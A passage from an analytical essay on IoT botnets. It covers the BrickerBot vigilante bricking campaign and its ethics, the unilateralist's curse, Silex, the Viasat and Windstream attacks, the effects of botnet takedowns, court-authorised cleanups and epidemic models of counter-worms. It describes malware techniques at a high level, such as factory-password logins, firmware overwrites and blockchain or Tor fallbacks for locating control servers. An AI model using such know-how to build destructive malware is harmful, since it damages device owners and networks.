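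The criticism of providers is convincing. Mirai infections almost disappeared from Telefónica Colombia's network, which suggests how much a provider can do. But if the company achieved this with ordinary security measures, its success also weakens the claim that only sabotage was fast enough.

Janit0r's evidence that BrickerBot was working came mainly from published attack statistics. Akamai, which delivers and protects web traffic, saw 89% fewer attacks above 100 gigabits per second in the first quarter of 2017 than a year earlier, and none in the second quarter. But Mirai did not exist in early 2016, so the 89% fall can't simply reflect the loss of Mirai bots. The second-quarter result fits Janit0r's account better, but providers were also securing devices at the time, and Hajime was keeping Mirai off some of them.

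F5 Labs, the research group of a network security vendor, had noticed a lull in attacks on such devices by August 2017. Its researchers speculated that vigilante software such as BrickerBot or Hajime might be responsible. After Janit0r's retirement statement, Justin Shattuck of F5 Labs wrote that the group would love to believe Janit0r's claims because they would confirm its own data. But he thought the group could responsibly only speculate without more evidence.

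Janit0r's plan also had conflicting aims. Bricking was meant to reduce attacks, but also to alarm companies into fixing their products. If attacks become rare, companies have less reason to hurry, and the time gained is wasted if nobody fixes the products. Janit0r came to worry about this. SC Media's *BrickerBot creators announce retirement from active operations* reports that a "crying wolf" effect was among the reasons for stopping, and nyoshimizu records Janit0r's suggestion that BrickerBot's success had made manufacturers complacent.

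### Objections and replies

Most of the people who lost a camera or router had done nothing wrong, and some could not have changed the password even if they had known about it. Mirai usually left an infected camera working, so BrickerBot was worse for the owner. The chemotherapy comparison also fails because a cancer patient agrees to the treatment and hopes to benefit from it, whereas the camera's owner had no say and most of the benefit went to people the camera might have helped to attack.

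Janit0r replied that owners, providers and manufacturers should answer for the harm their devices do. *Internet Chemotherapy* proposes treating an insecure device as an "attractive nuisance", a legal term for something dangerous that a property owner leaves where it may tempt trespassers. This has some merit, since an infected camera harms strangers. But a court would hear the owner's side first and could make the manufacturer pay instead, whereas BrickerBot put the cost on whoever owned the device.

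A remote attacker also can't reliably tell what a device is for. The product types in BrickerBot's code include home cameras, printers, corporate network equipment and a Dell system for managing servers. Janit0r admitted that, judging by their leaked logins, some of the cameras BrickerBot attacked seemed to be at airports and other important facilities. British officials warned of a threat to airports and nuclear sites at about the same time, and Janit0r commented, "Oops." Janit0r decided only afterwards that BrickerBot needed better ways to recognise risky targets. That August, by Janit0r's account, attacks on Latin American networks cut off service to a few million customers of the Venezuelan phone company Movilnet.

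An airport camera with a factory password is already open to anyone, including someone who would disable it at a worse moment. That is a good reason to warn the airport, but a much weaker reason to break the camera without knowing what depends on it.

F5 Labs raised a more practical objection, that destroying a device achieves nothing if the owner replaces it with one that is just as insecure. This sometimes happens, but not always. Sierra Tel closed the hole in its modems. In India, users noticed that providers had blocked Telnet and SSH across the country. Janit0r also claimed that the campaign against Hikvision and Dahua led to firmware upgrades on a huge number of devices. In all three cases, the improvement came from people repairing or protecting devices that still worked, which supports warning people about insecure devices more than destroying them.

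Shattuck also thought 10 million devices was tiny compared with the 8.4 billion that Gartner expected to be in use in 2017. This is the wrong comparison, because most of those 8.4 billion were useless to botnets. Mirai never controlled more than about 600,000 devices at once. If BrickerBot had permanently disabled 10 million devices that Mirai could infect, botnet operators should have had great difficulty finding replacements.

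BrickerBot apparently did not stop large botnets from growing. Satori, a new Mirai variant, grew rapidly in November and December 2017 by exploiting one previously unknown flaw, as Janit0r acknowledged. Dozens of Mirai variants were still active in early 2018, and Hajime reached its largest size that May. BrickerBot may have shrunk the pool of insecure devices, but enough remained, or arrived soon afterwards, to support several large botnets.

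Shattuck wrote that gaining unauthorised access to devices and disabling them is illegal, whether the damage is temporary or permanent. He added that proposed protections for security researchers under US copyright law would not cover attacks on equipment that the researcher doesn't own. A good motive might earn a lighter sentence, but the access would still be unauthorised. Janit0r's legal exposure also extended beyond the broken devices, because the retirement statement describes commandeering hundreds of thousands of providers' routers as a base for the project without their owners' permission. Radware had identified only 223 active attacking devices, but those also belonged to other people.

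Janit0r stayed anonymous and cited a growing threat to their own safety as one reason for stopping. Unlike police acting under a court order, an anonymous vigilante doesn't have to answer for mistakes, so Sierra Tel's customers had nobody to seek compensation from.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even if Janit0r was sincere and had thought carefully about the harm, there is a reason to distrust the decision. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain this reason with a simple model in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Several people can each take an action that would affect everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each has to estimate whether the action would do more good than harm, and any of them may be mistaken. If the action is harmful, most will probably hold back, but it will still happen if just one of them is too optimistic.

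Let *p* be the chance that one person wrongly judges a harmful action to be good, and *N* the number of people able to take it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is:

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If ten people each have a 10% chance of mistakenly acting, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chance that at least one acts is therefore about 65%.

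| People able to act | Each has a 10% chance of error | Each has a 1% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg compare this to an auction in which everyone is guessing what an item is worth. The highest bidder tends to be someone who guessed too high, so a sensible bidder offers less than their own estimate. Similarly, a would-be vigilante should consider why other capable people have looked at the problem and done nothing. In one version of the model, both the true value of the action and the errors in people's estimates have a standard deviation of 1. If only one person is able to act, they should go ahead if their estimate is above zero, but if four people are able to, each should act only if their estimate is at least 1.

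The 65% figure assumes that the ten people make errors independently. If they have all read the same articles and would make the same mistake, the chance that someone acts is closer to 10%. People in computer security do share many sources and opinions, so the true figure is probably somewhere between the two. On the other hand, far more than ten people could write something like BrickerBot. Janit0r claimed to have had no hacking background, and Mirai's code was publicly available to adapt.

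Bostrom and colleagues also assume that the action has the same value whoever takes it, which doesn't fit bricking well. BrickerBot had separate instructions for different products, and its author at least thought about risky targets. Somebody less careful could destroy any device that accepted a factory password, so the danger also depends on who acts.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" as a remedy. Under it, people in this position should become less willing to act alone, whether by sharing information, accepting a majority vote or deferring to existing laws. They acknowledge that history doesn't clearly support this advice, because dissidents and whistleblowers who ignored it have often done good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this concession central to its objection. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better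 than the failures. They also suggest that other pressures may have held people back too much in the past, in which case the curse would have helped to offset those pressures.

Criminal law is such a pressure, and it arguably already discourages enough would-be vigilantes, though it works less well on people who expect to stay anonymous. If the people affected should also have a vote, a possibility Bostrom and colleagues consider, camera owners would be unlikely to vote for destroying their cameras.

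Janit0r's confidence was weak evidence in BrickerBot's favour, since the person who acts is likely to be the most confident. None of this proves that BrickerBot did more harm than good, because the calculation assumes that the action is harmful.

### Silex

Pascal Geenens, who investigated BrickerBot for Radware, predicted in 2017 that "There will be copycats", as Waterman reported for the news site CyberScoop. On 25 June 2019, an Akamai researcher found malware called Silex on his honeypot. According to Cashdollar (2019) in *SIRT Advisory*, it logged in with factory passwords, overwrote the device's storage with random data, deleted its network settings and shut it down. One version could attack almost any machine running a Unix-like system, including ordinary servers.

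Silexbot's author said he was a 14-year-old boy in Europe. Duo's *The Curious Case of Silexbot* quotes a message in the code in which he apologises to owners and complains about "skids", unskilled people who build botnets from other people's programs and boast about them. He later contacted Cashdollar and said he hadn't expected so much attention and was worried about getting into trouble. Cashdollar doubted that the author had realised how much collateral damage he might do.

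The Silex code that Cashdollar published includes a scrambled variable name much like those in BrickerBot's released module, so the boy may have copied part of that module. If he did, Janit0r enabled more people to brick devices by publishing the code, including at least one who was much less careful than Janit0r.

Silex ran for only about a day before its control server went offline, according to Trend Micro's *Silex Malware Bricks IoT Devices with Weak Passwords*. By then it had disabled nearly 4,000 devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Silexbot Bricks Nearly 4000 IoT Devices*. Mirai variants were infecting that many devices in less than four hours in early 2018, so Silex can hardly have made a noticeable difference to botnets, though it was a disaster for some owners.

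### AcidRain and the satellite modems

States can also have reasons to destroy devices. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, an attack disabled modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the US company Viasat. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. Britain, the United States and the European Union blamed Russia that May, according to CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*.

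The attackers had entered Viasat's management network through a misconfigured remote-access system, then used the network to overwrite data in the modems' memory. Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen (2022), in *AcidRain*, identified a program built to wipe modems and routers. Viasat confirmed to a reporter that their analysis was consistent with its own findings, according to The Record's *Viasat confirms report of wiper malware used in Ukraine cyberattack*.

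The attack also cut off remote monitoring and control of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. The attackers may not have known or cared that the turbines used the network. A vigilante who disables strangers' modems may not know what else will fail either, because a modem's address doesn't show what is connected to it.

How permanent the damage was depended partly on logistics. Viasat called the modems "not permanently unusable" in a statement quoted by TechTarget's *Viasat confirms cyber attack on Ukraine customers*, and a factory update could restore them. But iTnews' *Misconfigured VPN behind destructive Viasat attack* reports that the company and its supplier shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because this was the quickest way to reconnect people. The replacements could not fix the weakness in Viasat's own network that had let the attackers in, which needed a separate repair.

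### The loss of 600,000 routers in 2023

The largest well-documented case came in October 2023, when customers of the American provider Windstream lost their connections over three days. According to heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of routers of a US provider destroyed*, the outage affected about half of its customers, mostly in rural areas, and resetting the routers didn't help. Windstream had to replace them.

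Black Lotus Labs, the research group at the network company Lumen, later traced the damage to malware called Chalubo. Attackers had used it to run scripts that permanently overwrote the routers' firmware, according to CircleID's *Mystery Malware Takes Down 600000 Windstream Routers in Coordinated Attack* (2024). The researchers called it "a deliberate act intended to cause an outage" and could recall no other attack that had required replacing over 600,000 devices, SpeedGuide reports. They did not find out who carried out the attack or why. Many criminals had access to Chalubo, so its use does little to identify the attacker.

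Black Lotus Labs had better evidence of scale than anyone has produced for BrickerBot. Its researchers saw a sharp drop in the number of routers of the affected models on one provider's network during the outage. A similar count before and after one of BrickerBot's larger campaigns could have tested Janit0r's claims far better than a honeypot could. Researchers would still have had to check how many of the missing devices later came back.

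Windstream had to replace the destroyed routers to restore customers' internet service. The attack removed more than 600,000 devices from the pool of insecure machines at once, but probably only until the new ones arrived. It is unclear whether the new routers were safer, because Black Lotus Labs could not determine whether the attacker had used an unknown flaw, a weak password or Windstream's own management tools.

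## What happened after botnets were taken down

A takedown usually takes devices away from only one botnet, whereas bricking takes them away from all botnets, at least until the owners repair or replace them. Police seize or disable the control servers and sometimes arrest the operator, but the infected cameras and routers stay online with the same malware, weak passwords and faulty firmware. A Mirai bot that has lost its server still blocks the Telnet port, so rivals may have to wait for a reboot to clear it before they can infect the device.

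Takedowns can show how botnets compete. If botnets hold one another back, removing one should let its rivals grow. A takedown loosely resembles a natural experiment, in which events outside a researcher's control change one thing and leave the rest alone. But police tend to pick the biggest botnets, other things change in the same weeks, and nobody can see what would have happened without the takedown. Researchers can also rarely count how many of the lost devices went to each rival.

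### RapperBot's devices after an arrest

In August 2025, US authorities charged a 22-year-old Oregon man with running RapperBot, a botnet for hire, and seized its control servers. RapperBot had been competing with Aisuru for the same devices. Roland Dobbins, an engineer at the network company Netscout, told Krebs on Security (2025) that the remaining botnets "pieced out" RapperBot's devices, and that Aisuru's operators moved quickly to take their share. He said that even if an owner rebooted and cleaned a device, something else generally got in within minutes. A screenshot from the Chinese security company XLab shows someone using the arrested man's name while celebrating an Aisuru attack.

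This is the most direct account of one botnet taking over another's devices after an arrest, but it comes from one expert and doesn't include the number of devices taken. RapperBot was also fairly small. Meyer's slides list 30,000 to 50,000 bots in early 2025, while Nokia estimates roughly 100,000 video recorders in late 2024. XLab reported about 300,000 devices for Aisuru in September 2025. Even if Aisuru had taken all of RapperBot's devices, they would have made up between a tenth and a third of Aisuru's total.

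Aisuru was already growing by other means. According to XLab's sources, Aisuru's operators broke into the server that distributes firmware updates for Totolink routers in April, four months before the arrest. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025) describes a wave of new addresses joining attacks between 3 and 9 October. If rivals take over a freed device within minutes, few of RapperBot's former devices would still have been available by then. Many of the new addresses may not have been new devices, since 74% of the addresses in Aisuru's attacks were active for two days or less.

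By late October, Krebs on Security was reporting that Aisuru had infected at least 700,000 devices. The takedown probably helped the botnet, but can't explain growth on that scale.

### The seizures of March 2026

On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against the botnets Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Investigators from the US Defense Department, whose network the botnets had attacked, used warrants to seize domain names registered in the United States, virtual servers and other equipment. Canadian and German police targeted the botnets' suspected operators. According to court documents cited by the US Justice Department, Aisuru issued more than 200,000 attack commands, JackSkid 90,000, Kimwolf 25,000 and Mossad 1,000.

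The department said it aimed to cut the botnets' communications to prevent further infections and limit or end the attacks. It announced no cleanup of the three million infected devices.

If Aisuru, Kimwolf and JackSkid were a single operation, as Meyer's evidence suggests, the seizures removed at most two competitors rather than four. Nokia's *Breaking a botnet DDoS "Enigma" code* (2026) adds a fifth botnet, Cecilio, to the group. Two of the five had the same 15 port numbers in the same order in their settings, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The botnets also used five different ways of receiving orders, so blocking one would leave the others working. The main group might have kept some access to Cecilio, which the authorities did not disrupt, although Nokia thinks Cecilio was only loosely connected to the rest.

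### Control servers before and after

Censys checked the Aisuru control servers listed on ThreatFox, a public database where security researchers report servers they suspect of controlling malware. Only 9% of the listed addresses were still active after the takedown. Within four months, however, the number of listed addresses had more than doubled.

The 9% figure probably makes the seizures look more effective than they were, because control servers also disappear for other reasons. Lumen had blocked more than 550 Aisuru and Kimwolf servers in the four months before mid-January, according to FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets* (2026). Some of the 91% that disappeared would have done so without any police action. To isolate the effect of the seizures, Censys would need to know how many addresses survive a period of the same length without them.

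The doubling is even harder to interpret. Censys warns that a list compiled from volunteers' submissions contains false positives and depends on what people are looking for, and a well-publicised takedown is likely to make more people look for Aisuru. Some may also mistake imitators that reuse its code for Aisuru. One server can also direct thousands of bots, and an operator who has just lost most of their servers has good reason to set up spare ones. The longer list suggests that somebody was rebuilding, but it doesn't show that Aisuru had twice as many devices.

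Censys also counted devices that expose Android Debug Bridge (ADB), the maintenance service through which Kimwolf infects television boxes. The number fell by more than 500 just after the takedown and later recovered to about the level of a year earlier. This count is a poor guide to how many devices Kimwolf can infect. Seizing a control server doesn't turn off ADB on television boxes, and Kimwolf reached most of its victims through proxy software inside home networks, which Censys can't scan.

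### Attacks before and after

Two reports by Cloudflare, which protects websites and networks from attacks, allow a comparison of the largest floods.

| Quarter of 2026 | Attacks above one terabit per second |
|---|---|
| January to March | 130 |
| April to June | 805 |
| July to September | 251 |

The takedown came near the end of the first quarter. The number of very large attacks increased sixfold from the first quarter to the second, then fell by 69% in the third, to almost twice the first-quarter number. Cloudflare (2026) says the fall "possibly" reflects the police action. But seized servers stop sending commands immediately, so it would be odd for the main effect to arrive more than three months later.

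Other events could have affected these numbers. In its report for the first half of 2026, Cloudflare describes a shift towards reflection, in which attackers trick other people's servers into sending large replies to the target, so fewer bots can produce a big flood. One form of reflection grew by 580% in the second quarter and had almost vanished by the third. Meanwhile, in an operation called PowerOFF, police in 21 countries acted against customers and sellers of attacks. Cloudflare suggests this may explain why total attack traffic fell after April. The counts also cover only attacks Cloudflare blocked.

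### Devices before and after

Nokia, which helped with the takedown, reported in June that Kimwolf had stopped operating and that the 20 or more botnets now competing for television boxes were its fragments. Nokia's count of attacking devices rose from one million a day to eight or nine million over a year. Censys repeats these figures in its account of the aftermath, but about nine months of that year came before the seizures, so some of the increase may have too.

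Much of the growth had already happened by March. Meyer put Kimwolf alone at about three million devices by the end of 2025, and Nokia Deepfield's *Kimwolf* (2026) gives the same figure for bots active in attacks. If these counts are comparable with the daily totals, at least two million of the extra devices were infected before the police acted. The rest of the increase is still very large, so the takedown didn't shrink the total for long. But this doesn't show that the takedown caused the increase, because other operators had been copying Kimwolf's method since January.

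There is stronger evidence that the takedowns changed how the devices were divided among botnets. According to Nokia, record-breaking attacks became rarer and the typical attack smaller, while the new botnets together launched at least as many attacks a day as before, up to 10,000. We would expect this if many smaller operators had taken over one large operator's devices. The change helped targets that could survive a small attack but not a huge one, while all other targets faced more attackers.

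In 2025 the United States accounted for 75% of the volume of attacks through residential proxies, but its share then fell sharply and Brazil made up much of the difference. Nokia attributes this shift to the March action in its text, but in a chart caption it credits the disruption of IPIDEA, a large proxy service that Google had acted against in January. Because the two major disruptions were seven weeks apart, it is difficult to say which one caused the shift.

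A single internet provider in Latin America offers a much cleaner comparison, because it changed one thing on a known day. On 7 May it began blocking traffic between its customers' devices and known control servers, and attack traffic leaving its network immediately dropped by on the order of a terabit per second. Nokia, which reports the case, sells equipment for this purpose. The devices remained infected, so the provider has to keep its list of servers up to date.

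### Did Kimwolf survive?

In August 2026, two months after Nokia called Kimwolf inactive, CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* described a new version that was active months after the seizures. By then, police had arrested a Canadian man accused of running the botnet, and Canada had extradited him to the United States.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the new version on 3 February, more than six weeks before the takedown. The control servers it traced appeared between 18 December and 3 February. These findings are good evidence of what the developers had built by then, but not of whether the botnet was still running in August. CyberScoop adds that nobody knows whether the same people wrote the new version.

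The new version shows how operators respond to losing their servers. Kimwolf was disrupted twice in December 2025, when the domain names its bots used to find their control servers were taken down. The developers then put the server's address in a directory on the Ethereum blockchain. Thousands of computers keep copies of the blockchain's records, so no company can delete the entry on a court's orders. If that lookup fails, the bot contacts a hidden address on Tor.

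About a month after Google disrupted IPIDEA, the operators of another botnet, G3Proxy, moved their control servers from the United States to China. A takedown can therefore make later takedowns harder, even those of botnets it didn't disrupt.

### Competitors that supply one another

Lumen, which can see much of the traffic between bots and control servers, found that several of IPIDEA's competitors did not grow after it was taken down. They should have grown if the takedown had freed devices for them. IPIDEA lost about a quarter of its infected devices. Over the same period, Popa, a botnet behind the proxy service NetNut, shrank by about 15% and never fully recovered. Another botnet, Jaguar, also had heavy losses, and a fourth, Kookeey, stayed about the same size.

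Lumen thinks Jaguar probably shrank because the action against IPIDEA also disrupted the spread of Jaguar's own malware. Proxy services that are short of devices rent access to other services' devices. IPIDEA had links to at least four other large services, which probably helped it recover. By early July it had passed its old size, and it now uses close to ten million addresses a day.

Because services rent devices to each other, a service can keep running after its own botnet is taken down. After Dutch police took down the botnet behind ASOCKS, its operators did not rebuild it, but the service was back to normal almost at once because it resold other botnets' devices. The police spoke of 17 million addresses, but Lumen had counted between 100,000 and 200,000 infected devices, so the takedown may have removed far less than the announcement suggested.

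Lumen also finds several proxy programs on many of the devices. These programs can apparently share a television box more easily than two attack botnets can share a camera, perhaps because a proxy customer seldom needs the whole connection. So how much operators compete depends on what they do with the devices, and a takedown can hurt a botnet's suppliers and customers as well as help its rivals.

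### Mozi's shutdown

Mozi had no control server for police to seize, but it lost most of its activity in August 2023, first in India and a week later in China. ESET's *Infamous IoT botnet Mozi taken down via a kill switch* (2023) traced the loss to an update sent to the bots. The update stopped the malware, replaced it with a new program, shut down some system services and closed several ports.

Whoever sent the update had Mozi's private signing key, and the program's code was closely related to Mozi's. The Record reports that ESET therefore suspected either the botnet's creators or the Chinese police, who had arrested the creators in 2021. No one has publicly identified the sender. For a device's owner, the update was much like Hajime, because an unknown person had changed the device and closed some of its ports without asking.

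*MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, 2026) found that Mozi was still spreading nearly two years after the shutdown. Over ten months in 2025, the researchers recorded its break-in attempts on decoy addresses, and for about four of those months they also queried the bots for their lists of other bots. They found 12,501 infected addresses on an average day. Böck and colleagues had found about 17,100 bots a day before the shutdown, so Mozi may have been only about a quarter smaller, although the two studies counted differently.

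Nobody seemed to be running Mozi. Five versions of the malware and five configuration files circulated throughout, and no new ones appeared. The most recent flaw it exploited dated from 2022. Mozi could carry on because, unlike Mirai, it doesn't need an operator's loader to infect new devices.

Half of the infections lasted less than 10.5 hours and the average was about two days, so most of the bots were not left over from 2023. Mozi must have infected devices repeatedly since the shutdown. Mohammed and colleagues have no measurements from the months just after it, so their results can't show whether the update missed many devices or Mozi collapsed and then grew back.

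The simple model of infection predicts that a botnet will regrow after a takedown, because the size at which it settles doesn't depend on how many bots it starts with. Suppose the basic reproduction number, R₀, is 2, an infection lasts two days on average, and a cleanup removes 99% of the bots without fixing any devices. The botnet would return to half its old size in about nine days and to 90% in two weeks. A lasting reduction requires fewer vulnerable devices. Mozi's update also closed ports, which would slow regrowth, but only for as long as the ports stayed closed.

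The pool can also grow without any change to the malware. In September 2025, the number of infected addresses at one Pakistani provider rose from 4 to 1,014. The malware had not changed, so Mohammed and colleagues suspect that old or discontinued devices had come onto the network.

Someone with the signing key might still be able to use what is left of Mozi. Its most common configuration files tell bots to report to a web address that is offline but still registered. A future cleanup might start with the 83 bots that stayed active throughout the measurements, because 71% of the others had at least one of them in their lists. Removing those 83 could make it harder for the remaining bots to find each other, but the remaining bots would still be infected.

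### Cleanups with legal authority

The same limitation applied at the end of August 2026, when the authorities disrupted Sality, a botnet of Windows computers that dates from at least 2003. *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026) reports that the operation cut more than 15,000 computers off from the botnet's operators. Somebody still had to find the infected computers and clean them, according to CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades*.

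Police have sometimes also removed the malware from infected computers. In 2019 French gendarmes did this with Retadup, a Windows worm whose main control servers were in France. The antivirus company Avast had found a way for the server to make the worm delete itself. With a prosecutor's approval, the gendarmes replaced the criminals' server with their own, and the worm was removed from more than 850,000 computers that connected to it. Most were in Latin America, outside French jurisdiction, but the gendarmes did not have to search for them or break in, because the worm was designed to contact the server.

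The FBI used a similar method in 2024 and early 2025 against PlugX, spying software that spreads on USB drives. French investigators and the security company Sekoia had worked out how to trigger PlugX's built-in delete command. Under a series of warrants, the FBI sent that command to about 4,200 computers in the United States. This removed the malware, but plugging in another infected drive could bring it back.

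Cleaning up routers can require something closer to Hajime's method. Criminals had installed Moobot, a relative of Mirai, on Ubiquiti routers that still had their default passwords, and Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, then used Moobot to add its own spying tools. In early 2024, according to the U.S. Justice Department, the FBI also used Moobot to copy and delete the stolen data and malicious files, then changed the firewall rules to block remote management until the owners could secure the routers. The change was reversible and left the default password in place, so a factory reset without a new password would expose the router again.

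Hajime had also blocked ports with firewall rules, but the FBI's process was very different from a vigilante's. A judge had approved the plan, and the government had tested it on the same kind of router. The rule that allows a single US warrant to cover hacked computers in many districts also requires investigators to make reasonable efforts to notify the owners. If the commands had broken a hospital's connection, the hospital would have known who was responsible.

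Botnet takedowns can change people's devices without their consent. In April 2026 the FBI sent commands to thousands of American home and office routers that the GRU was using to redirect people's internet traffic. The owners did not know beforehand, as iTnews reported in *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies*. According to the U.S. Justice Department, the commands collected evidence and removed the GRU's settings. The FBI urged owners to take further steps themselves. Schneier's objection to worms that act without asking applies here too, although a court had at least considered the owners' interests before the FBI accessed their routers.

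In an earlier case, the authorities first warned owners. The warning, in February 2022, was about Cyclops Blink, Russian malware on firewalls and routers made by WatchGuard and Asus, and WatchGuard released a removal tool the same day. Thousands of owners cleaned their devices, but most of the original infections remained by mid-March. The U.S. Justice Department then went to court for permission to disable the devices controlling the botnet. The Russian group behind Cyclops Blink had lost an earlier botnet, VPNFilter, to a court-authorised operation in 2018, and Cyclops Blink seems to have appeared by June 2019.

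A vigilante could copy some of these precautions. BrickerBot's author could have tested the code on more devices, and Wifatch left owners a message. But no vigilante can get a warrant. These safeguards also limit how many devices an operation can reach. A US warrant didn't let the FBI change the GRU's routers in other countries. The FBI's router operations covered hundreds or thousands of devices at a time, while the four botnets of March 2026 had more than three million.

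## Models and tests of competition and counter-worms

Researchers use mathematical models and simulations to study how a rival botnet, a counter-worm or a mass repair changes the number of infected devices. They can't rerun real events to see, for example, what the botnets would have done in March 2026 without the police seizures. A few researchers have also built defences and tested them.

### Two strains and one pool

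Suppose that a host pool contains N devices and that two strains of malware can each infect all of them. Lockout is perfect, so a device carries one strain or none. Two numbers describe each strain:

- β is the number of devices that one bot would infect per day if every device in the pool were free.
- γ is the rate at which infections end, mostly through reboots. If an infection lasts half a day on average, γ is 2 per day.

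Their ratio, β/γ, is the basic reproduction number R₀, the average number of machines one bot infects before the strain loses that bot, when every other machine in the pool is free.

Let S be the number of free devices, and I₁ and I₂ the numbers carrying each strain, so that S = N − I₁ − I₂. A bot scanning at random finds free devices in proportion to S/N. The daily change in the first strain's bots is therefore:

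change in I₁ = β₁ × (S/N) × I₁ − γ₁ × I₁

The second strain follows the same equation with its own β₂ and γ₂. A strain on its own grows until its gains equal its losses. This happens when β × S/N = γ, which leaves S = N/R₀ devices free.

The strain that would leave fewer devices free on its own drives out the other, which ecologists call competitive exclusion. If two strains with R₀ values of 2 and 1.5 compete for a pool of 100,000 devices, the stronger one settles at 50,000 bots and leaves 50,000 devices free. With only half the pool free, each bot of the weaker strain causes 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 new infections before the strain loses it, so the weaker strain dies out. This happens even if the weaker strain starts first. Alone, it would leave about 66,700 devices free, so the stronger strain would arrive with an effective reproduction number of 1.33 and grow.

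If infections last 12 hours, the weaker strain can halve about every day and a half once the stronger one has levelled off. But if their R₀ values are nearly equal, at 2 and 1.99, halving takes about ten weeks.

Competition doesn't reduce the total number of infected devices in this model. The pool ends up with 50,000 bots, the same number as without the weaker strain.

### How a weaker strain can survive

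The weaker strain survives if it alone has the password for more than about 16,700 of the 100,000 devices. It needs about 66,700 free devices in all, and the stronger strain still leaves 50,000 free among those it can enter.

| Devices only the weaker strain can enter | Stronger strain's bots | Weaker strain's bots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 0 |
| 15,000 | 35,000 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 13,300 |
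| 30,000 | 0 | 33,300 |

When the weaker strain has 20,000 private devices, about 10,000 of its bots are on shared devices, which it keeps reinfecting from its private ones. Above 25,000, the strain with the higher R₀ dies out instead, because there are too many devices it cannot infect. If each strain had enough private devices, both would survive.

The weaker strain also benefits if the stronger one fails to lock it out of every device, because it can then spread to some devices that are already infected. When R₀ is 2 for the stronger strain and 1.5 for the weaker one, the weaker strain survives if it can enter more than a third of the stronger strain's bots. *Interacting viruses in networks* studies this kind of partial competition and gives the example of a person who uses both Firefox and Chrome.

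### "Winner takes all" on networks

In the simple model, every bot can reach every device. That suits Mirai, which scans the whole internet, but not malware that passes only between neighbouring devices. *Winner Takes All* (Prakash, Beutel and colleagues, 2012) extends the result to any connected network. A strain's strength is now β/γ multiplied by the largest eigenvalue of the network's table of links, a number that reflects how densely the network is connected. If the stronger strain's strength is above 1, it wins and the weaker one disappears completely.

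Their proof assumes that a cleared device can catch either strain again, that no device carries both at once, and that every device responds to a given strain in the same way, a condition they call "fair play". They also ran simulations, including one on a map of contacts among about 1.6 million people in Portland, Oregon. Each strain began with 30 infections and could have spread on its own. The weaker one grew at first, then died out.

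Their evidence from real products is much weaker. They chose three contests, including Facebook against Myspace, and used Google searches to estimate adoption. The loser nearly vanished each time, but a company can also lose customers because its product got worse. They acknowledge that Windows and Mac OS have coexisted for years, and suggest that rivals may coexist in such cases because one has a niche of loyal users, because parts of the network are weakly linked, or because the rivals are nearly equal in strength.

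*Competitive epidemic networks with multiple survival-of-the-fittest outcomes* (Ye, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) shows how to construct networks of any finite size in which either virus can win, depending on where the infections start. These networks must break the fair-play condition, under which the stronger virus always wins. In *May the Best Meme Win!* (2013), the viruses spread over different sets of links, and a better-connected network doesn't necessarily give a virus more infections. This model better fits a botnet that reaches television boxes through proxy services while its rivals scan public addresses.

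### What a defender has to achieve

A counter-worm that only locks malware out is another strain in this model. To drive out malware with an R₀ of 2, it needs a higher R₀. With an R₀ of 2.5, the defender's worm would hold 60,000 of the 100,000 devices, more of other people's devices than the malware had held, and the malware's effective reproduction number would fall to 0.8.

A cautious counter-worm is at a disadvantage, because scanning more slowly lowers β and deleting itself early raises γ. If the counter-worm with an R₀ of 2.5 halved its stay on each device, its R₀ would drop to 1.25 and the malware would eliminate it.

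The requirement is lower if the counter-worm can enter infected devices and remove the malware. Suppose its R₀ is *c* and both strains' infections end at the same rate. The counter-worm then settles at N × (1 − 1/*c*) devices, regardless of the malware. This leaves the malware only a fraction 1/*c* of the pool to infect, and takeovers make it lose bots *c* times as fast. Its R₀ of 2 therefore falls to an effective 2/*c*², which is below 1 when *c* exceeds about 1.41, so the counter-worm can win even if it spreads more slowly than the malware.

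Weaver and Ellis doubt that defenders can count on getting in through the hole the attackers used, because attackers routinely close it. A counter-worm built mostly from public exploits would need a second way in or a flaw in the malware itself. Mirai, for example, failed to close port 2323, though some operators have since corrected this.

Defenders can stop the malware by repairing devices, without competing for them. With an R₀ of 2, they have to protect half the pool, or 50,000 devices. If the repairs last, defenders have to make them only once, and the infection dies out among the remaining devices.

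Bricking also removes devices, but owners replace them. If the replacements are equally insecure, the defender has to destroy devices as fast as owners replace them just to keep 50,000 out of the pool.

| Average time before replacement | Devices to destroy each day |
|---|---|
| One week | 7,100 |
| 30 days | 1,700 |
| Six months | 280 |
| One year | 140 |

At 30 days, the defender would have to destroy about 600,000 devices a year to suppress malware in a pool of 100,000. If a fifth of the replacements were secure, the defender could eventually stop, but only after destroying roughly 250,000 devices. BrickerBot's effect is therefore hard to judge from the number of devices its author claimed to have destroyed, because it depends at least as much on what the owners bought next.

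In *Modeling, Analysis, and Mitigation of Dynamic Botnet Formation in Wireless IoT Networks*, Farooq and Zhu (2019) model malware that spreads directly between nearby wireless devices. They count merely switching a device off and on as patching, and assume that a patched device becomes vulnerable again. The defender therefore has to decide how often to patch each device. Patching interrupts service, especially at a device that connects many others, so they look for the schedule that controls the botnet with the least disruption.

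### Worms that hunt worms

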